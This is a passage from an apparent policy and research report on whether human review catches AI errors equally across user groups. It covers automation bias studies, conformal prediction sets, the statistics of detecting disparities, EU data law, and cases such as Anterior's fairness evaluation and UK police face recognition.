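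Replaying every consultation would take more time than the scribe saves. *From authoring to editing* cites a study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic health centres in which those who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes of record-keeping per eight hours of scheduled patient time. Replaying two seven-minute consultations would take longer than that. A doctor who replayed only the doubtful passages would miss inventions that look plausible. A deployer could instead replay a small random sample in full, which would also measure the catch rate. Either way, someone has to keep the recordings long enough to replay them, which reduces privacy.

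Reviewers who spend equal time on every segment also hear a smaller share of some users' speech. In the Whisper study, segments from speakers with aphasia were about twice as long as the others, so a reviewer with just enough time for a typical control segment would hear only about half of one from a speaker with aphasia.

Reviewers who have the audio still need to understand the speaker, and the Philadelphia court reporters struggled to understand recordings of African American English. They wrote their transcripts from scratch, so their result is not a catch rate. Reviewers with an AI draft might do better, because the draft helps with unclear words, or worse, because a plausible wrong word influences what they hear. Neither that study nor the one by Biro and colleagues measured how many errors people catch when they correct AI transcripts of accented or impaired speech, which is the figure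 a deployer would need.

### Whether people correct biased advice

An AI system can also treat a group unfairly without making a factual error, for example by recommending job applicants from one group over equally good applicants from another. Human oversight should help if people notice and resist such advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output with too little scrutiny, could prevent this, as could algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard output even when it is good.

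Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this at the University of Washington with 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates had similar qualifications. Two of these were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check. Because participants had to choose three, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate chose two from one group and one from the other.

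Each person first chose candidates without AI and then saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias imitated the preferences of real language models, and the severe bias recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. The table shows how often people chose a White majority for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner or construction manager.

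| AI recommendation | Chose a White majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% |
| Severely favours White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favours the others | 25% |
| Severely favours the others | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, it favoured White candidates in 74% of cases, and people using it did so in 75%. When it was severely biased, it favoured them in every case, and people did so in 90%. Compared with the rate of about 49% when people decided without the AI, they removed about a fifth of the severe bias and none of the moderate bias.

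A low opinion of the AI gave reviewers limited protection from its influence. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-White candidates. Taking an implicit association test first (a timed sorting task that measures associations between race and status) shifted choices by about 13% towards candidates who defied the stereotype. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the test has not been shown to work as a remedy.

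The design made following the AI unusually easy. Since the candidates were equally good, a participant who accepted its advice never chose a worse applicant, and the unfairness would show up only across many decisions. The participants also weren't professional recruiters and faced no consequences. But real reviewers also see one case at a time and often have little time for each.

Professionals followed AI advice much less in a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task or decided how much of a loan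 to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how their chosen applicants had performed.

About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

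The warning made no detectable difference. Professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the grades differed by two steps, and they followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Even this weak influence changed the outcome. Without AI, they favoured women over men with similar profiles. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also led them to disfavour Italian applicants.

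Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low rate of agreement as algorithm aversion, because most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. So people can ignore most of a system's recommendations and still be influenced by its bias. A reviewer who overrides advice for reasons unrelated to the bias reduces the effect of good and bad advice alike, and any influence the advice still has remains biased.

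In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. Both experiments support that conclusion, but people followed AI advice much more strongly in one than in the other. The difference could come from the participants, the pay or how the advice appeared on the screen, since the experiments differed in all three. A deployer therefore can't assume that automation bias measured in one setting will be as strong in another.

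### Showing reviewers several possible answers

A system can also give the reviewer a list of possible answers instead of one recommendation. The list is longer when the model is less confident, so the reviewer can see the model's uncertainty, but this can help some groups more than others.

The usual method for making such lists is conformal prediction. Suppose a model has to name the occupation of a person in a photo. The deployer takes 19 photos with known answers and records the probability that the model assigned to the right answer for each. The second-lowest of these probabilities, say 15%, becomes the cutoff. For each new photo, the list contains every occupation with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives guitarist 70%, singer 20% and speaker 6%, the reviewer sees "guitarist, singer".

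If the new photos resemble the 19, the list contains the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. This share is the list's *coverage* (a different use of the word from the share of cases a model decides alone). In symbols, for a list $C(x)$ and a right answer $y$,

$$P[\,y \in C(x)\,] \ge 0.9$$

The guarantee holds for all photos together, not for each group. The lists might contain the right answer for 94% of younger people and 82% of older people, and if two thirds of the photos show younger people, the average is still 90%. Equalized Coverage requires 90% in every group:

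$$P[\,y \in C(x) \mid \text{group } a\,] \ge 0.9 \quad \text{for every } a$$

A deployer can achieve this with a separate cutoff for each group, for example 25% for younger people and 5% for older people. For the photo of the guitarist, the same probabilities now produce the list "guitarist" if the person is young and "guitarist, singer, speaker" if the person is old. Both groups get the same guarantee, but the list for the younger person is much more useful.

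Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested the effect on people's decisions. They recruited 600 participants for three tasks: naming a person's occupation, from 20 options, after seeing a photo for one second; naming an occupation from a short biography; and identifying the emotion in an actor's voice. The model's accuracy was 70% to 79%, depending on the task. The accuracy gap between its best and worst groups was 22 percentage points for photos by age, 3 for biographies by gender and 8 for voices by gender.

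For each task, 50 people worked without help, and three other groups of 50 each used a different kind of list. Two kinds were conformal, one with a single cutoff and the other with Equalized Coverage. The third, average-k, used a single cutoff chosen to produce a set average length. Everyone answered 50 questions after 20 practice ones.

The odds ratios in the table show how much the lists multiplied the odds of a right answer compared with no help, after adjusting for each item's difficulty. If people are right 70% of the time without help, an odds ratio of 1.37 raises that to 76%, and one of 0.91 lowers it to 68%.

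| Task and group | Average-k | Single cutoff | Equalized Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, younger | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photos, middle-aged | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photos, older | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photos, age unknown | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies, women | 1.91 | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies, men | 1.42 | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Voices, women | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Voices, men | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.12 |

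Cresswell and colleagues define disparate impact as the difference in benefit between groups, and measure it by dividing the largest odds ratio in a task by the smallest. Using Equalized Coverage instead of a single cutoff increased this ratio in all three tasks, from 1.26 to 1.51 for photos, from 1.12 to 1.33 for biographies and from 1.01 to 1.28 for voices.

The length of the lists may explain this. To reach 90% coverage for a group the model does badly on, the method has to add more wrong answers to that group's lists, while it can shorten the lists for groups the model does well on. The largest difference in average length between age groups rose from 0.75 answers to 3.16. It rose from 0.03 to 0.43 for biographies and from 0.07 to 0.71 for voices. Shorter lists narrow the choice more, and a list with one answer amounts to a recommendation.

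Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend lists of equal average length. Across their experiments, larger differences in length went with larger differences in benefit. But they didn't test a method designed to equalise length, and some of their results don't fit this pattern. The average-k lists for biographies differed in length by only 0.01 between men and women, yet their ratio of 1.34 was as high as with Equalized Coverage. For photos, average-k had a larger difference in length than the single cutoff (1.10 against 0.75) but a smaller ratio (1.11 against 1.26). Equalising length is reasonable to try, but it may not make the benefits equal.

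The finding about Equalized Coverage is firmer because the researchers predicted it in advance and it appeared in all three tasks, though that agreement across tasks would happen by chance one time in eight. The estimates for individual groups are less certain. Only 91 of the 1,400 test photos showed older people, giving about 160 answers for each kind of list, so the apparent harm to that group could easily be noise.

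The measure also doesn't account for each group's starting accuracy. If a list helped the worst-served group most, the gap in accuracy would shrink, but the unequal benefit would still count as disparate impact. With the photos, younger people benefited most, and the model was already most accurate on them, so the lists widened the gap.

The people who worked without lists were less accurate for the same age groups as the model. If this is common, reviewers are least accurate for the users who most need them, and an equal catch rate is the wrong default assumption. But people's accuracy varied less between groups than the model's, so passing a case to a person could still narrow the gap.

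### When one kind of case dominates the queue

Concentrated review also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. Pesenti and colleagues found that deferral systems send reviewers a disproportionate share of cases from rare categories. In their chest X-ray data, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When three standard methods deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the collapsed-lung images.

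To test more extreme mixes, they retrained models that sort galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth", making one class rare in the training data. With two of the three methods, about 90% of the deferred images came from the rare class. Judging by the X-rays, ordinary mixes are probably less extreme. If the test images had contained the same 3% of collapsed lungs, collapsed lungs would have made up only 12% to 16% of the deferred cases.

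The researchers then had 226 people classify 150 deferred galaxy images each, without telling them the proportions or whether their answers were right. One group saw equal numbers of both classes. The others saw 135 images of one class and 15 of the other. All the images came from the same two pools, so differences in difficulty can't explain the results.

People classified 72% of the smooth images correctly when these made up half of the set, but only 62% when they made up nine tenths. When smooth images were rare, people classified 79% of them correctly, which was not significantly different from the balanced set. The reported averages imply that accuracy on non-smooth images also fell, from about 78% in the balanced set to about 65% when non-smooth images dominated.

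The participants seem to have expected a more even mix. Those who saw 135 smooth images labelled about 84 of them smooth. Even if they also labelled the other 15 images smooth, they used that label for only about 99 of the 150 images, or 66%, when the correct share was 90%. Pesenti and colleagues compare this to students who doubt their answers after choosing "B" several times in a row. In the skewed sets, people who switched answers after a long run of identical ones were more likely to be wrong. That analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is less certain than the drop in accuracy.

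The skew mainly moved errors from one class to the other. Accuracy averaged over the two classes didn't differ significantly between the sets (p = 0.735). Overall accuracy, which is what a deployer cares about, was 75% in the balanced set and 65% to 66% in the skewed ones, because most of the images in those sets belonged to the class on which people had become worse.

Research on visual search has found the opposite problem, in which people miss rare targets, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in mammograms. Pesenti and colleagues looked for this prevalence effect and didn't find it.

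The experiment varied the class of the image, which was also the right answer. A user group doesn't determine the right answer, so a reviewer who sees only notes for patients with long pauses still has to decide whether each note is right. Applying the result to concentrated review of one group is therefore an inference. The share of notes that contain errors could matter there. In the earlier example with 10,000 outputs, 1.9% of the outputs a reviewer sees under uniform review are wrong, compared with 10% for a reviewer who sees only group B. If the prevalence effect applies, the second reviewer will be more alert and catch a larger share of the errors. If reviewers expect errors to be rare, as the galaxy result suggests they might, they could start to doubt their own corrections.

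In that example, concentrated review would correct fewer errors than uniform review only if it lowered the catch rate from 80% to below about 15%, so a moderate drop wouldn't make it a bad policy. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven. This would take little effort, but they have not yet tested it.

### Measuring the catch rate for each group

Biro's method could supply the missing figures for speech. *From authoring to editing* proposes using simulated consultations with planted errors to train doctors. If the patients in these consultations had different accents or speech impairments, the same exercise would estimate $d_g$ for each group. Doing it with and without the recording would show how much access to the audio helps.

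Planting identical errors in every group's notes would show whether reviewers read some patients' notes less accurately. But if the scribe omits more for patients with aphasia, the overall catch rate for those patients also depends on how well reviewers notice omissions. The residual error formula requires a catch rate for the mix of errors the scribe makes in each group's notes, so in a second test, researchers should plant each kind of error as often as it occurs in that group. They should also count correct statements that reviewers change into wrong ones, which the formula leaves out.

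Such a test doesn't have to be huge if the difference is large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 80% and 60%, the number of planted errors that reviewers must read in each group is about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.8-0.6)^2} \approx 78$$

Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% takes about 290 readings per group. Both numbers should be higher in practice, because several readings by the same doctor are not independent. Ten doctors who each read eight flawed notes per group could reveal a large difference, if the test also includes enough correct notes that the doctors don't expect an error every time.

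## Whether deployers can detect the disparities

A deployer has to find out that a disparity exists before it can give some users more review or test whether reviewers miss more of those users' errors. Ordinary review often won't reveal the disparity. The deployer may have checked too few outputs from the affected group, its reviewers may overlook more errors in those outputs, or it may not know who belongs to the group.

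### How many outputs to check

The formula for planted errors also gives the number of outputs a deployer has to check to compare two groups' error rates, $e_A$ and $e_B$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, it needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[e_A(1-e_A) + e_B(1-e_B)]}{(e_A-e_B)^2}$$

outputs from each group. In 2023, Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Telling these rates apart takes

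$$\frac{7.84 \times (0.0167 + 0.0119)}{0.005^2} \approx 9{,}000$$

checked outputs per group. If a group makes up 5% of traffic and staff review a random 2% of all outputs, they review one of the group's outputs for every 1,000 that the system produces. Collecting 9,000 of them takes 9 million outputs.

| Error rates | Checks needed per group | Total outputs (5% group, 2% review) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% and 1.2% | 9,000 | 9 million |
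| 2.4% and 0.8% | 960 | 960,000 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 430,000 |
| 12% and 4% | 180 | 180,000 |
| 10% and 1% | 100 | 100,000 |

In the clinic example, full review lowered the error rates from 12% and 4% to 2.4% and 0.8%, so detecting the disparity takes more than five times as many checks after review as before. A deployer should therefore look for disparities in the AI's raw output as well as in the corrected version.

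The estimate of 9 million outputs is somewhat too high, because the other users supply 19 times as many checked outputs, so their error rate is known very precisely. About 5,400 checks from the small group would be enough, which would take 5.4 million outputs in total.

Outputs from the same person tend to succeed or fail together, which increases the sample a deployer needs. If each user supplies 30 outputs and the correlation between them is 0.05, the deployer needs about 2.5 times as many outputs as it would if they were independent. A deployer that tests 20 groups at a 5% significance threshold will also get one false alarm on average even if no disparity exists. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests prevents most false alarms but nearly doubles the required sample.

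A deployer that knows which users belong to the group can check more of that group's outputs. If staff check all of them, they reach 9,000 checks after 180,000 total outputs instead of 9 million. A small clinic could still take years to produce that many, and the developer would probably have changed the software by then. But the clinic would need only about 2,000 total outputs to tell a 10% error rate from a 1% one. Small deployers that look for disparities can therefore find only the large ones.

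Choosing test cases selectively can also reduce how many are needed. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method that picks each new case by how much it is expected to reveal. On a deliberately biased hate-speech detector, the method's error over the course of the audit was three to four times lower than with ordinary sampling, though the advantage had largely disappeared after 1,000 cases. The method needs a stock of cases whose groups and correct answers are already known, so it suits a prepared test better than live traffic.

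### When reviewers miss more errors in one group

More checking doesn't help if the reviewers' catch rate differs between groups. Suppose the true error rates are 10% and 5%, and reviewers catch 40% of the errors in the first group and 80% in the second. The deployer then records

$$0.10 \times 0.40 = 0.05 \times 0.80 = 4\%$$

for both. A larger sample would only make it more confident that the groups are equal. Unequal catch rates can also create a disparity on paper where none exists. If both true rates were 5%, the deployer would record 2% and 4%, and might give extra review to the group whose errors its staff already catch.

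Missed errors make disparities harder to detect, even when reviewers miss the same share in both groups. If reviewers catch 40% of errors in each group, true error rates of 10% and 1% appear as 4% and 0.4%, and the number of checks per group needed to detect the difference rises from about 100 to about 260.

A deployer that has measured each group's catch rate with planted errors can divide by it: 4% divided by 0.40 gives the true 10%. Without planted errors, it can have two people check the same outputs independently and count how many errors both find. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way. Suppose there are 1,000 outputs per group. In the first group, each reader finds 40 of the 100 errors, and about 16 of these are the same. The estimated total is

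$$\frac{40 \times 40}{16} = 100$$

In the second group, each reader finds 40 of the 50 errors, and they have 32 in common, so the estimated total is 50. Each reader reports 40 errors in both groups, but the overlap shows that the totals differ.

This method works only if the readers miss errors independently. If some omissions are hard for everyone to notice, the readers will mostly catch the same easy errors and the estimate will be too low, especially for the group with more omissions. For transcripts, giving one reader the recording would help.

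Software can sometimes find faulty human judgments without an answer key by looking for labels that don't fit the patterns in the rest of the data. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested this on photos of faces, using labels that the researchers had corrupted for one group. The software flagged 3.1% of that group's labels before corruption, 9.3% at 25% corruption and 15.0% at 50%. With complete corruption, the signal weakened. If reviewers consistently misjudge a group's outputs, such software may miss their mistakes because they look like the normal pattern.

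### How risk-stratified review distorts the figures

When a deployer concentrates review on risky outputs, the reviewed outputs don't represent the rest. In the earlier example of routing by confidence, people reviewed 1,000 of 10,000 outputs: 800 from group A with 72 errors and 200 from group B with 20. If the reviewers find every error, the error rates among reviewed outputs are 9% for A and 10% for B, but the true rates across all outputs are 1% and 10%. Most of B's errors were never reviewed because the model gave those outputs high confidence scores.

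A very good targeting method creates the same problem. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked hiring decisions by a score meant to measure the bias in each one. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random selection. This works very well for finding people to help, but harmed candidates are 11 times as common among the reviewed decisions as among all decisions, and the review misses the other 45%.

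The remedy is to add a small random sample of the outputs that the queue leaves out, and to record each output's chance of selection. The deployer can then weight each error by the inverse of that chance:

$$\hat e_g = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i \in S_g} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of outputs in the group, $S_g$ is the set that people reviewed, $y_i$ is 1 if output $i$ was wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that it was selected for review. A reviewed output counts once if it was certain to be selected and 20 times if it had a 5% chance.

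Suppose the deployer adds a random 5% of the 9,000 outputs outside the queue, or 450. On average, these include 410 from A with 0.9 errors and 40 from B with 4 errors. The estimates are then

$$\hat e_A = \frac{72 + 20 \times 0.9}{9{,}000} = 1\%, \qquad \hat e_B = \frac{20 + 20 \times 4}{1{,}000} = 10\%$$

which are the true rates. The estimate for B is imprecise, with a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points. If the deployer knows the groups and takes 200 of the 450 from B, the standard error falls to 1.5 points.

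The weights can make a large difference. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports an audit in which people reread 350 LinkedIn records that Qwen, a language model, had labelled. They found 62 cases that the model had missed and 8 that it had wrongly flagged, or about 8 to 1. After weighting, the estimated ratio for the whole collection was 22 to 1, which implies that the audit had sampled unflagged records less heavily. But weights can't make up for finding too few errors. In a test on synthetic data, an audit of 400 records found only four misses, and the estimated share of the bias due to misses was 45% when the true share was 12%.

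No formula can correct for outputs that had no chance of being selected. If a manager picks a few notes that look interesting, the deployer also has no known selection probabilities to use in a correction.

Random checks can also show whether the queue needs to change. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) compares cases from a queue of uncertain predictions with suspicious cases outside it. Reviewers check these pairs in random order, and the outside cases replace part of the queue only if they contain clearly more errors. In experiments on detecting computer attacks, the comparisons used about 5% of the review budget on average, and reviewing the revised queues corrected more errors than reviewing the original ones. Nobody seems to have tried this on differences between user groups.

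### Finding out who belongs to a group

All these comparisons require group labels, and many deployers don't have them. The most direct solution is to ask users, who know their own first language or diagnosis better than any software. But some won't answer, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose the software's error rate is 15% for half of a group's members and 5% for the other half, so the true average is 10%. If 20% of the first half answer and 60% of the second, the deployer will measure 7.5%. People whose speech the software handles worst may well be the least likely to complete a form, especially if they have to fill it in by speaking.

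Self-reported labels can also be too broad, as the wide spread of error rates among Wormald and Harrington's thirteen speakers suggests.

A deployer can infer a user's group from a name, an address or a voice. US researchers have estimated ethnicity from census lists of surnames. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study that used postcodes as a stand-in for race and also used software to group speakers by how similar their voices sounded.

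Wrong guesses about who belongs to a group usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a group makes up 5% of users and has an error rate of 10%, compared with 1% for everyone else. If a method recognises 80% of the group's members and wrongly labels 5% of other people as members, more than half of the people it labels as members are not, because the group is small. The deployer would measure error rates of 5.1% for people labelled as members and 1.1% for everyone else, a gap of 4 points instead of 9, and would need almost three times as many checks to detect it.

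Wrong guesses about users' groups can also exaggerate a disparity. If software identifies only the group members with strong accents, and they get the most errors, the measured error rate will be too high for the group as a whole. A deployer can ask a small random sample of users for their real group to estimate how often the guesses are wrong and check whether wrongly labelled users have unusual error rates.

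### Searching for badly served clusters without labels

A deployer can also use software to search for clusters of users with unusually bad results, without specifying any groups in advance. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, on a system that had put students at a disadvantage for more than ten years before anyone noticed.

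From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency used a simple scoring rule to look for students who were wrongly claiming a grant for those living away from their parents. The rule gave higher scores to students who were younger, in vocational education or living close to their parents. Staff used the scores to choose whom to investigate, so people were involved throughout. The rule didn't use ethnicity, but students with a non-European migration background got high scores more often. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

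The clustering software starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which results vary most. Holstege and colleagues built the clusters on 80% of the data and tested them on the remaining 20% to avoid counting chance patterns as findings. They applied this method to 214,599 students from 2014 and found three clusters.

| Cluster | Students | Classed as high risk | Estimated non-European background |
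|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly vocational, close to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| Mostly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| University only, far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

The software found the affected students without any information about their background. It was almost certain to find a cluster with high scores, because the clusters used the same three traits as the scoring rule. This cluster also had the largest share of students with a non-European background, which is the more informative result.

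The researchers needed outside data to learn that. Statistics Netherlands calculated the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance, rounded the numbers to the nearest ten and withheld groups smaller than ten. Neither the agency nor the auditors saw any individual's background. Where a statistics office offers such a service, it avoids most of the problems with self-report and guesswork.

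A cluster is also a poor substitute for the group. By these estimates, the high-risk cluster contains only about 35% of the students with a non-European background, so extra protection for the cluster would miss nearly two thirds of them.

The method is harder to apply to errors. Every student had a risk score, but the agency knew the right answer only for the 3,179 students its staff had investigated, so Holstege and colleagues compared scores instead of errors. To find clusters with many wrong notes, a clinic would first have to check thousands of notes. Its data would also have to include a variable related to the problem, such as speaking rate or the share of silence, because otherwise the affected patients would be spread across all the clusters.

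### The law on recording sensitive traits

In the EU, privacy law limits what a deployer may record. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation but not age or gender. A diagnosis of aphasia is health data. First language isn't a special category, but it may reveal someone's ethnic origin, which is one.

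The AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk AI systems ("developers" in this report) a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended that basis to deployers. It came into force in July 2026 and added Article 4a to the Act. Under that article, deployers of any AI system may "exceptionally" process special categories of data to look for biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination.

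The processing has to be strictly necessary. The European Commission had proposed to require only that it be necessary, but the legislators restored the stricter wording, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Article 4a also sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective enough.
- The deployer limits reuse of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation.
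- Only authorised people have access, and the deployer documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The deployer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have worked.

A clinic could rely on this article to compare errors in the notes of patients with and without aphasia. It would first have to consider whether testing on anonymised recordings would be enough. The ban on sharing makes it hard to send labelled notes to the developer or pool them with other clinics, even though a single clinic may have too few notes to detect a difference. The clinic may also have to collect the data again after an update, because it must delete the old data once it has corrected the bias.

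The article allows such tests but "does not create any obligation" for deployers to look for bias. The Act comes closest to such a duty in Article 27, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its amended form. Article 27 covers public bodies, private providers of public services and some financial companies that use high-risk systems. Before first use, they will have to identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them and the arrangements for oversight and complaints, but they could do this without measuring error rates.

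### Anterior's evaluation of its own system

One of the most detailed published attempts to compare error rates in a deployed system comes from Anterior, the company that built the system. Its software assesses requests for prior authorisation, the approval that US health insurers often require before a treatment. It reads the patient's records, applies the insurer's medical guidelines and recommends either approval or escalation to a person. It never recommends a denial.

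In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) compared the software's recommendations with the decisions of experienced nurses in 7,166 real cases under 27 guidelines. They measured fairness by error rates rather than approval rates because medical needs differ between groups, so equal approval rates would not show that the software was equally accurate. The software wrongly recommended approval in 230 cases and escalated 203 unnecessarily, an overall error rate of 6.0%.

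The company decided in advance to accept a difference of up to 5 percentage points. It then checked whether the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within that range, which is better than treating a non-significant difference as proof of equality.

| Comparison | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the difference (points) | Power to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 3,961 / 2,544 | 5.8% / 6.3% | −1.7 to +0.7 | 100% |
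| Aged 22–50 / 51 and over | 2,241 / 4,545 | 5.8% / 6.3% | −1.7 to +0.7 | 100% |
| Low / high income, judged by insurance | 358 / 1,571 | 5.9% / 5.7% | −2.6 to +2.8 | 88% |
| Non-white / white | 164 / 757 | 6.7% / 7.3% | −4.8 to +3.7 | 51% |

The results for sex and age are strong evidence against a large disparity in these cases, and they held after Selvaraj and colleagues adjusted for differences between guidelines. The result for income is weaker because the interval includes an error rate about 50% higher for people with low incomes.

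The comparison by race is inconclusive, as Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge. The software took patients' race from their documents, where it was missing in 86.9% of cases. The non-white group had only 164 cases, with about 11 errors. After adjustment for guidelines and one other trait, the interval extended beyond 5 points in all three versions of the analysis.

Cases that mention race may also differ from the rest. Their error rate was about 7.2%, compared with about 5.9% for cases that don't. That difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the missing cases would give the same result.

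A tolerance of 5 percentage points is also generous when the average error rate is 6%. A group with an error rate of 10.9% would pass, although its rate is almost twice the average. The measured differences for sex and age are much smaller than 5 points, so the tolerance didn't affect those conclusions, but another deployer that copied it could miss a serious disparity.

The error rate also combines two kinds of mistake with different consequences. A wrong approval costs the insurer money, while an unnecessary escalation can delay a patient's treatment. If one group had 5% unnecessary escalations and 1% wrong approvals, and another had the reverse, both would have an error rate of 6%. Selvaraj and colleagues don't report wrong approvals and unnecessary escalations separately for each group.

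The evaluation treats the nurses' decisions as correct, so it can't detect a bias that the nurses share with the software. If the nurses could see the software's recommendation, automation bias may also have hidden some errors. The evaluation included only cases that a person had reviewed. It used broad groups and made no comparison by disability, first language or way of writing.

All three authors work for Anterior, so the company assessed its own product and chose the groups, the tolerance and the measure of error. The paper reports its gaps openly, and nothing in it suggests that Anterior hid an unfavourable result. But a buyer has to take the figures on trust, and Selvaraj and colleagues call for independent audits.

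### What hospitals and governments measure

University of Minnesota researchers analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of getting worse. Healthcare Dive reports that among hospitals using these models, 61% said they had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44% said they had tested them locally for bias. Richer hospitals were more likely to run these tests, and the University of Minnesota School of Public Health describes a growing divide between rich and poor hospitals.

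In 2024, 82% of hospitals using AI models evaluated them for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% after deployment, according to Healthcare Dive's account of a report by ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office. Fewer evaluated all or most of their models, and a hospital that tested one model for differences between men and women could answer yes to the bias question. The earlier survey's figure for bias was 44%, but it counted only local tests, so part of the rise may reflect the change in the question. Neither survey covers AI scribes or chatbots specifically.

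British police are the clearest example of a deployer that reviewed every output and still needed an outside test. Officers run around 25,000 searches a month, using face recognition software to compare pictures of suspects with about 19 million custody photos. According to the government's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software, a trained operator and an investigating officer must check every possible match. The search function dates from 2013, but the government commissioned the test only in late 2023.

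The National Physical Laboratory measured how often the software returned a match for someone who wasn't in the database. The journalist Tom Quinn reports rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. About 140 test searches per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. But officers can't easily calculate this error rate from their daily work, because they usually don't know whether the person they're searching for is in the database.

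The police also had reasons not to act on the result. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes documents showing that the bias had been known for over a year. Police forces successfully argued against a measure that reduced the bias, because the measure also produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only the week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), despite regular contact with the police and the government. The government has since bought a different algorithm that it says can run without significant demographic differences.

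The Ontario government recommended AI scribes to doctors without establishing how well they worked for different patients. CHCH reports that 11 of the 20 approved vendors had submitted no third-party audit, and quotes the auditor general's finding that nobody had comprehensively evaluated whether the products reduced the risk of bias. Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* treats the reliance on vendors' own information as the most important finding, ahead of the invented text that made headlines. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also calls for more bias tests of a government service that verifies people's identity from their faces.

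Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the audit covered products from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. The products have probably improved since then, but clinicians' review of individual notes doesn't address the auditor's criticism about bias.

### Test sets, vendor reports and complaints

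A purpose-built test is usually a more practical way to detect small disparities than waiting for live traffic. The Dutch collection that Patel and colleagues used contains between 9,000 and 13,000 read utterances from each of five groups: native children, native teenagers, non-native teenagers, non-native adults and people over 65. Each recording has a group label and a correct transcript, so a developer can compare groups in an afternoon. But each group has only 45 to 71 speakers, so the results may depend on who took part.

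Such a test can show a deployer changes that an average hides. When Patel and colleagues trained a recogniser on artificially varied recordings, its average word error rate fell from 44.6% to 39.3%. Among people reading aloud, the rate fell from 41.6% to 35.0% for native children but rose slightly, from 57.2% to 57.5%, for non-native adults.

Whether a deployer detects a disparity also depends on the measure used. OpenAI's small Whisper model had the highest average error rate of the five systems but the smallest disparity by several measures, because it also did badly on the groups that the others handled well. Patel and colleagues recommend reporting more than the average, including how much the error rate varies between and within groups.

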